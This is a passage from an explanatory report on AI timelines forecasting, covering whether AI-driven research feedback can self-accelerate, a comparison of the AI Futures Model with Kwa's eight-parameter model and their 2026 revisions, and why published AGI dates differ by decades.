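The 1 is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. Multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points, so tripling it adds about 7. The unknown x is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

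Better algorithms have added about 7 points a year, which has taken a tripling of research effort each year. Each point has therefore required about 15% more effort than the last, so the loop sustains itself only if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

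To estimate x, the paper starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff who answered a survey about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 said AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln(4) / 16, or about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.087, or 0.56, which is too low for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

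A feedback loop with a constant strength of 0.56 would still matter to a forecaster. If outside inputs keep growing, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate they would produce on their own by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

The return of 1 is the least reliable of the published inputs, because it was calculated with the same division that overstated Stockfish's return almost threefold. The division also combines different periods, since the tripling of efficiency describes models from 2012 to 2023, while the growth in staff and chips is mostly from 2022 onwards. With Stockfish's return of 0.825, the threshold rises to 19% a point. But if algorithmic efficiency now grows tenfold a year, the highest recent estimate, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would exceed it. The paper's answer changes from no to yes once efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year.

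The estimate of 6.5 relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise ability exactly as more training compute does. That assumption would be wrong if algorithms help mainly at large scale. The estimate also comes from a comparison across models, so it may have the same selection bias as other estimates from past models. Part of such an error would cancel if the slope and the return came from the same data, because a flatter slope would go with a higher return. But here they come from different studies.

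The fourfold figure is the easiest to dispute, but correcting it mostly strengthens the paper's conclusion. The table shows several measures of AI's help across the same 16 points.

| Measure | Increase | Increase per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey of technical workers, low end | 1.4-fold | 2% |
| METR survey, high end | 2-fold | 4% |
| Anthropic staff survey | 4-fold | 9% |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8-fold | 13% |
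| Needed to reach the threshold | 12-fold | 15% |

People judge their own productivity badly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the fourfold figure very likely too high and cites an influential 2025 study in which AI had a negative effect on engineers' productivity. The volume of merged code is more objective, but it is a poor measure of how much of the code was worth writing, and its eightfold growth began in 2024, before the 16 points did. The fourfold figure and the 16 points also concern different models.

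Making engineers faster raises research effort by a smaller factor, because experiments still take compute. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third in research, a fourfold gain for researchers raises total effort 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

The same slope of 6.5 gives a threshold for the economic loop. If one ECI point raised a company's budget for training compute by 15% in the long run, ability could accelerate even if algorithms didn't improve. Nobody has a credible estimate of that response, since investors fund most of the companies' spending based on their expectations.

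### Is the return rising?

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average is still 9% per point, but the last four points gave 17% each, which is above the threshold. The paper's authors think the return is probably increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

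A second way to estimate x uses spending. If AI counts in research as a number of workers adjusted for their quality, x equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a factor for how much quality one ECI point adds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts that factor between 0.15 and 0.3, based on older studies. At 0.3, companies would have to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI for x to reach 15%. At 0.15, x would stay slightly below 15% even if they spent their whole research budgets on running AI.

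No company publishes that share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, it must have started at 1% or less, so AI's part in research spending must have been very small at the beginning of the year. It may still be far below half, but it would soon reach half if it kept growing at that pace.

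Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In laboratories' own tests, recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems.

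These results show that AI does more research work and does it better, but they do not measure whether algorithms improve faster as a result. The few direct examples of AI improving algorithms show modest gains. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 1% gain equals about three days of ordinary progress.

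Outsiders cannot reliably measure whether algorithmic efficiency has grown faster since coding agents appeared, because their estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are too uncertain. The finding that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way therefore depends on the calibration rather than on direct observation of the growth rate. It is still the better-supported view, since most corrections to the laboratories' figures lower the result, but it is not a reason to expect the same in 2027.

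People close to the work often make predictions about automation rather than an explosion. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Such a system would satisfy Good's premise, but whether an explosion followed would still depend on r and s. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

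### What delays change

The calibration treats the loop as if an improvement helped research immediately. In reality a company has to turn a discovery into a new model, train it, test it and give it to its researchers. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model built around a *reproduction number*:

reproduction number = χ × a / h

Here a is how much research productivity could rise with better AI, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and h is how quickly progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, each gain leads to a larger gain in the next generation of systems. The calibration has essentially the same threshold, and its corresponding value is 0.56.

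The delay limits how fast the loop can run but does not change the threshold. A small lead over a company's expected path can grow at a rate of at most ln(reproduction number) / delay, however much research the company does. The table shows the shortest time in which such a lead could double.

| Reproduction number | Six-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
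| 1.5 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months |

A loop just above the threshold could therefore run for years before anyone noticed it in a graph of AI progress. Observers could also mistake fast progress for a loop above the threshold, because a company that spends more on chips and staff can progress quickly with a reproduction number well below 1. Burtsev concludes that researchers should measure the feedback and the rising difficulty from one generation of models to the next. He estimates neither, and his simulations compare mechanisms without forecasting dates.

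Acceleration may also be temporary. As one approach to AI nears its limits, h rises and the reproduction number falls below 1 again, unless somebody finds a new approach. A single component that AI can't improve can have the same effect. If two parts of training each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them, even cutting that part's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency.

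AI companies also learn from one another by hiring each other's staff, reading papers and using the same tools. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is enough. A calibration based on the productivity of one company's staff, like the one behind the 9% estimate, would leave out this effect.

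## Does a more detailed model give a different forecast?

A modeller has to simulate a feedback loop year by year to forecast a date from it. Two published models do this for almost the same process. The AI Futures Project published its AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, on 30 December 2025, and Thomas Kwa of METR published a model with eight parameters on 10 February 2026.

### Three stages of the AI Futures Model

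The first stage ends with the automated coder. The modellers define it as an AI system that, working alone on 5% of a company's compute, gets as much coding done as the company's programmers would without any AI. A company could reach this point and still gain from keeping its programmers.

To estimate when an automated coder will arrive, the modellers work out how much effective compute accompanied each time horizon on METR's trend. They extend that relationship to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, which gives the effective compute required. They then draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve matches their estimate of how much AI helps today and reaches 100% at the level required for an automated coder.

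The model assumes that extra coding labour speeds up research less than proportionally. It takes the square root of the labour, so 100 times as much counts as 10 times as much. It then combines the result with experimental compute, using a substitutability of about 0.87, so a shortage of chips eventually holds research back. The modellers' 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

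In the second stage, AI takes over research taste. The model measures taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median one, so each standard deviation multiplies that value by about 1.5. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all of the company's AI research.

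The third stage runs to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Progress can now accelerate through taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Let m be the percentage gain in taste from 1% more effective compute, and β the difficulty exponent from the growth equation for algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of research speed then takes this many times as long as the one before:

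2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, and taste alone does not sustain an acceleration. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter. Growth in compute and further gains in coding also speed up progress, and the median simulation takes about five years to go from the automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland himself forecasts two years, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

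The main parameters differ greatly in how much evidence supports them:

| Parameter | Value in December 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months | METR's data, plus a choice of which period to trust |
| 80% time horizon an automated coder needs | About 125 years (Lifland); 3 years (Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author) | Judgement |
| Whether each doubling comes faster than the last | Somewhat faster | Mostly a theoretical argument |
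| AI's present help with coding | Equivalent to 1.8 times as many engineers | Judgement |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times | Judgement |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Faster than β in 38% of simulations | Analogy with how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |

The two forecasters' horizon requirements differ by a factor of about 40, or more than five doublings. At a steady 5.5 months per doubling, that is almost two and a half years.

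### Why full coding automation moved back

With its parameters at their medians, the April 2025 model behind AI 2027 gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons accelerated and in September 2028 if they did not. The December model gives December 2031 for the same milestone, between three and five years later. Its authors broke down the larger gap:

| Change | Delay | Type of change |
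|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates all coding | 2 years | Diminishing returns added, a bug removed, a more cautious estimate of AI's early help |
| New estimates, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year | Parameter values |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year | Input forecasts |
| Experimental compute included | 1 year | Structure |

The earlier model implicitly assumed that improvements never get harder to find, so if AI doubled the pace of research, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The modellers noticed this assumption only when they rebuilt the model. They say better modelling moved their forecasts more than new evidence did, although about two of the five years come from new values and input forecasts.

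### Kwa's eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reduces the same process to two equations:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is human research labour, and f is the share of AI research and development that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. Humans work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so when f is 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. AI does its own tasks so quickly that they never delay the research.

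The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute, and β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent v measures how much automation increases as AI improves. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so raising f from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

Kwa assumed that efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that the research staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. He drew the other parameters independently from ranges. The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032, though another passage in his note gives mid-2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is between 300 and 3,000 times what it is today.

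Three of his simplifications are deliberately cautious. His model leaves out time horizons, so they cannot accelerate. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, whereas the larger model's curve would level off at 105% and so crosses 100%. Tasks cannot substitute for one another, while the larger model allows a little substitution. A fourth makes the date earlier, because more compute can raise research output without limit even if labour stays fixed.

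Kwa also does not model research taste as a separate skill. He regards early taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding. Without a separate measure of late taste, his model can estimate when research will be automated but gives little indication of how fast AI improves afterwards.

### Structure and parameter values

The two models' headline dates are for different milestones, so they don't show which model is faster. With Lifland's parameters, the larger model gives a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, two years before Kwa's model reaches 99% automation of AI research and development. But in an exchange with Lifland, Kwa equated the full automation of coding with about 95% on his measure. With every parameter at the middle of its range, his equations reach 95% in the spring of 2030 and 99% in early 2033. Going from 95% to 99% takes almost three years because it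 requires about 110 times more effective compute.

The feedback loop has little effect on Kwa's date. If automation adds nothing to research labour, the same calculation reaches 99% automation only about nine months later. This is because the exponent on labour is low, about 0.21 at the middle of his ranges. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies the labour on each remaining task by more than 60, but research output by only 2.4. Most of the progress comes from growth in compute, which Kwa set as an input to the model. In his sensitivity analysis, changing labour's share of research also barely moves the date.

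A single parameter value can affect the forecast more than the whole loop. Lifland's β of 0.315 is near the bottom of Kwa's range. Using it in Kwa's equations, with everything else at the midpoint, brings 99% automation forward from early 2033 to 2030. The two exponents are not fully comparable, because the models measure research effort differently.

The larger model's date also depends heavily on its input values. Kwa's most serious complaint was that changing the parameter for accelerating time horizons moved the date by 21 years. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect with his own settings. Switching from accelerating to steady growth moved his date from 2029 to 2034, and a steady doubling time of four months moved it back to 2030.

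Structure matters more for the late dates. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives after 2085, while nearly all of the 40 simulations Kwa plotted reach 99% automation in the 2030s. Lifland thought this implausibly confident, and Kwa replied that his overall view was less certain than his model. Kwa's model is so confident because it draws its parameters independently from ranges with fixed ends. By his account, a date after 2036 would need both slow automation and a high β, and independent draws rarely produce both. The model also leaves out the possibility that compute growth stops or that AI fails to acquire some essential skill.

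### Kwa's objections and the modellers' replies

Kwa objected most to the role of the time horizon. He thought nobody could say what a three-year horizon means, since long projects also involve more feedback from managers and more details to keep track of. A 125-year horizon seemed to him far longer than AI would need before experiments and taste became the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years, which is why his own requirement was lower. More broadly, the team replied that they used the horizon only to set the effective compute an automated coder needs. Other methods could also set it, and the team had wanted to try some but ran out of time.

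He also noticed that small changes to the time-horizon setting lengthened the period after the automated coder from 2.7 years to more than four, although the horizon should no longer matter by then. A team member tested this by delaying the automated coder in two ways. Making the doublings accelerate less put it in January 2040, and lengthening the current doubling time put it in December 2039. Superintelligence followed four years and two months later in both cases. The takeoff was slower because it started later, when compute is growing more slowly.

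Some objections remained unresolved. The model treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste, but Kwa pointed out that the best few people set the direction for everyone else. The team had meant to change this but had not got to it. Kwa also doubted that anyone knows whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. The team's evidence for the shape of this relationship is a survey of 12 people, who can only have been judging differences within the human range.

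Kwa wanted to replace time horizons with *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. He argued that even rough figures rule out very late dates. If AI multiplied coding labour by 1.6 at the start of 2026, his formula gives an automated share of 37.5%. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, automation is rising too fast for Lifland's 125-year requirement to be right, and coding should be automated before about 2045. The team then corrected its 1.6 to 1.8, which makes the rise even faster. Lifland replied that there was too little evidence about uplift or the shape of its trend to support a narrower forecast.

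More evidence was available by July, but it was hard to interpret. Kwa (2026) started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Assuming each line was as valuable as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, his February model needs little revision, because its midpoint path reaches a doubling in the summer of 2026.

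### The revisions of April and August 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both relied on METR's new task suite and results for newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Some of this change came from the new suite rather than the newer systems.

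Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He changed his view of what the scale means by judgment, without a measurement that required it, and this would have moved the forecast earlier even if the trend had stayed the same.

A steady extrapolation gives an idea of how much each change mattered. From Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a three-year horizon is 12.3 doublings away and a one-year horizon 10.7. The old settings take 68 months and the new ones 43. Between a quarter and a third of the 25-month difference comes from the lower requirement, depending on which change one makes first. The faster doubling time accounts for the rest. (The published median moved less than 25 months because the full model has accelerating doublings and other inputs.)

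In August the AI Futures Project changed the method itself. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon, and gave uplift the most weight. They also published a version of the uplift method with only three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

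Here u is today's uplift and U is the uplift when the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for the doubling time. Together they give 21 months, or May 2028. The table keeps U at 20, counts from mid-August 2026, and varies u and the doubling time.

| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
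| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | February 2032 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2030 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 4 is the average from Anthropic's staff survey. The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, with a correction for Claude Mythos Preview being ahead of the company's trend. There were only two surveys, and the figure from the first is the median answer of heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the figure from the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

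The full model gives a date about seven months earlier than its three-parameter version, because uplift in the full model grows faster and faster as the last coding tasks disappear. This difference is smaller than the effect of moving one column to the right in the table. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August post quotes the full model's results for Kokotajlo's uplift method from the model's website, with a median of October 2027, a 10th percentile of November 2026 and a 90th percentile of May 2031.

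Other readers questioned the new measures. One pointed out that a large speed-up for programmers does not show that AI can work without them, because multiplying the output of zero programmers still gives zero. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up shows how close it is to doing everything. That is plausible for most tasks, but the automated coder depends on the last few, and a gradual trend is least informative about those. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it is a looser measure because it also rises when companies use more of their compute to serve customers, and competition can hold it down.

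The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the parameters for every method and all the methods feed into the same simulation of effective compute. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing values, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have biased them. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

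| Revision in 2026 | Kind of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faster doubling time (April) | New systems and a new task suite | Earlier automated coder |
| Required horizon cut from three years to one, Kokotajlo only (April) | Judgement | Earlier automated coder |
| Uplift and revenue added (August) | Method | Slightly earlier automated coder overall |
| Time to retrain systems with new algorithms (August) | Structure | Slower takeoff |
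| Faster improvement in research taste, Lifland only (August) | Unpublished test results | Faster takeoff |
| Forecasts assume the fastest technically feasible progress (August) | Definition | No allowance for deliberate slowdowns |

The last change affects what the dates mean. Earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, though some of the forecasters had assumed no such delays. Since August, a median of 2028 has meant 2028 if there are no such delays, so it is not a forecast of when the automated coder will actually appear. The AI Futures Project had listed no newer timelines revision by 2 October.

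### Is the extra detail worth having?

The extra parameters add little to a forecast of when AI will automate coding or most AI research. In both models, that date depends mainly on how fast effective compute grows and how much of it automation requires. This is easy to see in Kwa's equations, which a reader can work through in an afternoon. The larger model contains the same dependence, but Kwa needed about an hour with two of its authors before he felt he had a decent understanding of it. Its authors point out that five settings on their website account for most of the variation, which is also an argument for a smaller model.

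More parameters would be easier to justify if someone could test them against past data. Kwa considered running his model on data from before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The problem is worse for the larger model, which has more unobserved quantities to set. A detailed model can fit the short record in many ways, and a bug in it can go unnoticed for months, as one did in the model behind AI 2027.

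However, building a detailed model can expose mistakes that go unnoticed in a simple one. The AI Futures team did not realize it had ignored diminishing returns until it had to write down how research effort becomes efficiency. The team also needed to study policies that restrict compute, so the August version simulates the training of each new system. This showed that takeoffs in earlier versions had been too fast. Kwa's model cannot be used to study compute restrictions.

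In 2013 Nagy and colleagues compared two rules for forecasting the costs of 62 older technologies, one in which costs fall steadily over time and another in which they fall with cumulative production. The production rule did only slightly better, because production usually grew exponentially too. This suggests that a model with more inputs is unlikely to forecast much better than a plain trend over time while those inputs keep growing at their usual rates. If compute growth slows after 2028, a model that includes compute should do better than a trend line, but Kwa's eight-parameter model is detailed enough for that. The extra parameters in the research-taste stage are useful only for forecasting what happens after AI has automated the research, where the modellers have the least evidence.

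## Why do the forecasts differ by decades?

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's much smaller one give dates within a few years of each other, but the range across the field is far wider. Kokotajlo's simple calculation from August 2026 gives 2028, the latest large survey of AI researchers gives 2042 or 2098 depending on the question, and Davidson's semi-informative priors give a median after 2100. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future, and partly because they are predicting different events or attaching different conditions to their dates.

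### Forecasts of different events

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people call the arrival of AGI. *Capability* exists when some system can do the work, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when organisations build that ability into widely used products and workflows. *Social effects* begin when productivity, employment or national security changes measurably. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

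Most of the models forecast capability, even when the milestone's name suggests something else. Cotra's date for transformative AI, for example, is the year a developer could afford to train it.

Even one forecaster's dates for capability and deployment can be about a decade apart. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually do half of those jobs less than three years after that, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. Adding the two medians puts deployment in about 2044. Alexander compares AI with the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where it was invaluable, and he thinks AI has spread faster so far.

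Even forecasts of capability alone depend on how much human work AI must be able to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) analysed 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do half of all paid human tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years. When the tasks had to be done by a single broadly capable system instead of a collection of narrow ones, the date for 90% of tasks was seven and a half years later.

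The gap is larger still in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,714 people when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 people when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The resulting dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, or the full automation of labour.

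Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this 69-year gap to deployment, but the wording counts against that explanation, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Since occupations consist of tasks, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be close together.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions are so far apart. Before answering the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when four specific jobs, including surgeon and retail salesperson, would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. That may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. Also, only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The two forecasts reach a 10% chance just ten years apart, in 2027 and 2037, so most of the gap comes from how much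 probability respondents gave to very late dates.

The format of a question also affects the forecast. Respondents asked to give a year for a set probability reached a 50% chance for all tasks after 17 years, while those asked to give probabilities for set years reached it after 34. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that analysts also have to make judgements when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. A survey median of 2047 is therefore uncertain by a decade or so because of the survey's design alone.

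AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round of the survey, held in 2024, whose results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% dates had moved to 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, which still left a gap of 56 years. About 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and people at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers date from December 2024, before METR published its time-horizon trend.

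### Conditions attached to the dates

A date may also depend on a condition that people leave out when they quote it. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts what year AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert's answer was 2050. Both conditions make the date earlier because each excludes some of the futures in which AGI arrives late or never.

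The panel gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the panel's answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance reaches 50% some years later.

The AI Futures Project's forecast does not include the probability that somebody slows AI down, so the calculation has to add one. Suppose that with probability p a slowdown postpones the milestone indefinitely. The chance of reaching it by any given date is then (1 − p) times the published chance. In the full model's results for Kokotajlo's uplift method, the automated coder has a 50% chance of arriving by October 2027 and a 90% chance by May 2031. If p is 44%, the 90% falls to about 50%, so the median moves from 2027 to 2031. If p is above 50%, there is no median date, because the chance of ever reaching the milestone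 is below 50%.

The milestones still differ. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder only has to replace a company's programmers. The panel's AGI should come after the automated coder but no later than superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. Lifland expected two years between the automated coder and superintelligence, and the median simulation of December 2025 took about five.

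| | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Published median | May 2028 | 2050 |
| Event | AI replaces a company's programmers | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Date for the panel's event, with the condition kept | Between 2028 and 2033 | 2050 |
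| Effect of removing the condition | Later, depending on the chance of a slowdown | About 40% by 2050, with a median after that |

On these figures, different definitions explain at most five of the 22 years between the published dates. Removing the conditions moves both dates later but does not necessarily bring them closer together. The remaining 17 years or more therefore mostly reflect disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

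### Growth rates and the size of the gap

Forecasters who agree on the event and the structure of the model can still disagree about its inputs. If a milestone requires a million times today's effective compute, the gap is six orders of magnitude, and the time needed to close it is:

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(yearly growth of training compute × yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency)

The table also shows a smaller and a larger gap.

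| Training compute, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Three orders | Six orders | Twelve orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 1.9 years | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 11.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 years | 9.2 years | 18.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 8.5 years | 17.0 years | 34.1 years |

Forecasters argue most about whether algorithmic progress is threefold or tenfold a year, and the two estimates give dates less than two years apart when the gap is six orders of magnitude. Forecasts differ by decades only if the gap is much larger, or if growth in computing power slows and algorithmic progress slows with it, as in the last row.

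When computing power grows slowly, an error in estimating the gap to a milestone shifts the predicted date by more years. If AI doesn't reach the milestone before growth slows, it may therefore reach it much later. This is one reason a forecast can have an early median and still assign a substantial chance to very late dates.

The amount of compute required is more uncertain than the rate at which effective compute grows. According to Epoch AI, the requirements in Cotra's report range from 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. Crossing those 28 orders of magnitude would take about 50 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that she forecast, but only 27 at the measured rate of 10.7-fold. Faster growth has thus nearly halved the number of years between the two extremes, although nobody has settled which biological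 anchor is right.

Sarma and colleagues call the sensitivity of compute-based models to their parameters extreme. That description fits the older models better than the newer ones:

| Model | Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | From aggressive to conservative settings | 2040 to 2090 |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Newer data on computing power and algorithms | About 2040 to about 2030 |
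| AI Futures Model, in Kwa's test | Whether time horizons accelerate | 2028 to 2049 |
| AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's settings | The same | 2029 to 2034 |
| Time horizons under a compute slowdown | Slower growth in compute after 2028 | 2029 to 2033 for a one-month horizon |
| Kwa's eight-parameter model | Software improvements get harder to find more quickly | 2032 to 2034 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first changes many settings at once and the last changes only one. But one reason for the narrowing is that Cotra had to estimate the whole distance from the systems of 2020 to human-level AI, while later modellers could start from AI that already did part of the work and estimate only the rest.

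An effect can also be small because the modeller left out the important possibility. For instance, varying Kwa's eight parameters cannot show how much a halt in the growth of computing power would matter.

### Do present methods suffice?

All of these calculations assume that enough effective compute will produce the milestone. If current methods cannot reach it, the date depends on when somebody finds better ones, which is hard to predict from growth rates.

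Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI will arrive some time between 2028 and 2040 if present methods suffice, and between 2040 and 2100 if they don't, with every year in each period equally likely. The median then depends heavily on the probability of sufficiency:

| Chance that present methods suffice | Median date |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2035 |
| 60% | 2038 |
| 40% | 2050 |
| 20% | 2062 |

Two people could agree on every growth rate and both ranges and still make forecasts 27 years apart. Epoch AI's 2023 review shows the same kind of disagreement on a larger scale. The models that extrapolated computing power gave medians around mid-century, while most of those based on broad historical rates gave medians after 2100. Epoch AI interprets the late dates as mostly corresponding to futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

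The case for sufficiency, as Sarma and colleagues present it, is that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and there is no known reason for them to fail at any particular size. Scaled-up systems also do competent work in subjects as different as programming and medicine. Some apparent jumps in ability disappear when researchers score answers by the probability the system assigned to them instead of marking them right or wrong, so progress may have been smoother and easier to extrapolate than it looked.

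However, a system can keep getting better at predicting text without acquiring everything that general intelligence requires. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Developers may also run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The version of this view that matters most to forecasters is that present systems also lack the creativity to invent their own replacement. In that case, the research feedback loop could not overcome these limits, because automated researchers would keep refining a method that can't produce general intelligence.

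Recent results support the view that current methods are sufficient for problems with checkable answers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85% by February 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation. Such scores are less informative about work that takes months and has no clear measure of success. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence would come from seeing whether systems from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar tasks, not just whether their benchmark scores keep rising.

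The dispute is also not clear-cut, because "present methods" keep changing. Reward-based training and longer reasoning became central to leading systems only after Cotra wrote. Someone who said in 2020 that predicting text was not enough could call them the missing innovation, while a believer in scaling could call them ordinary refinements.

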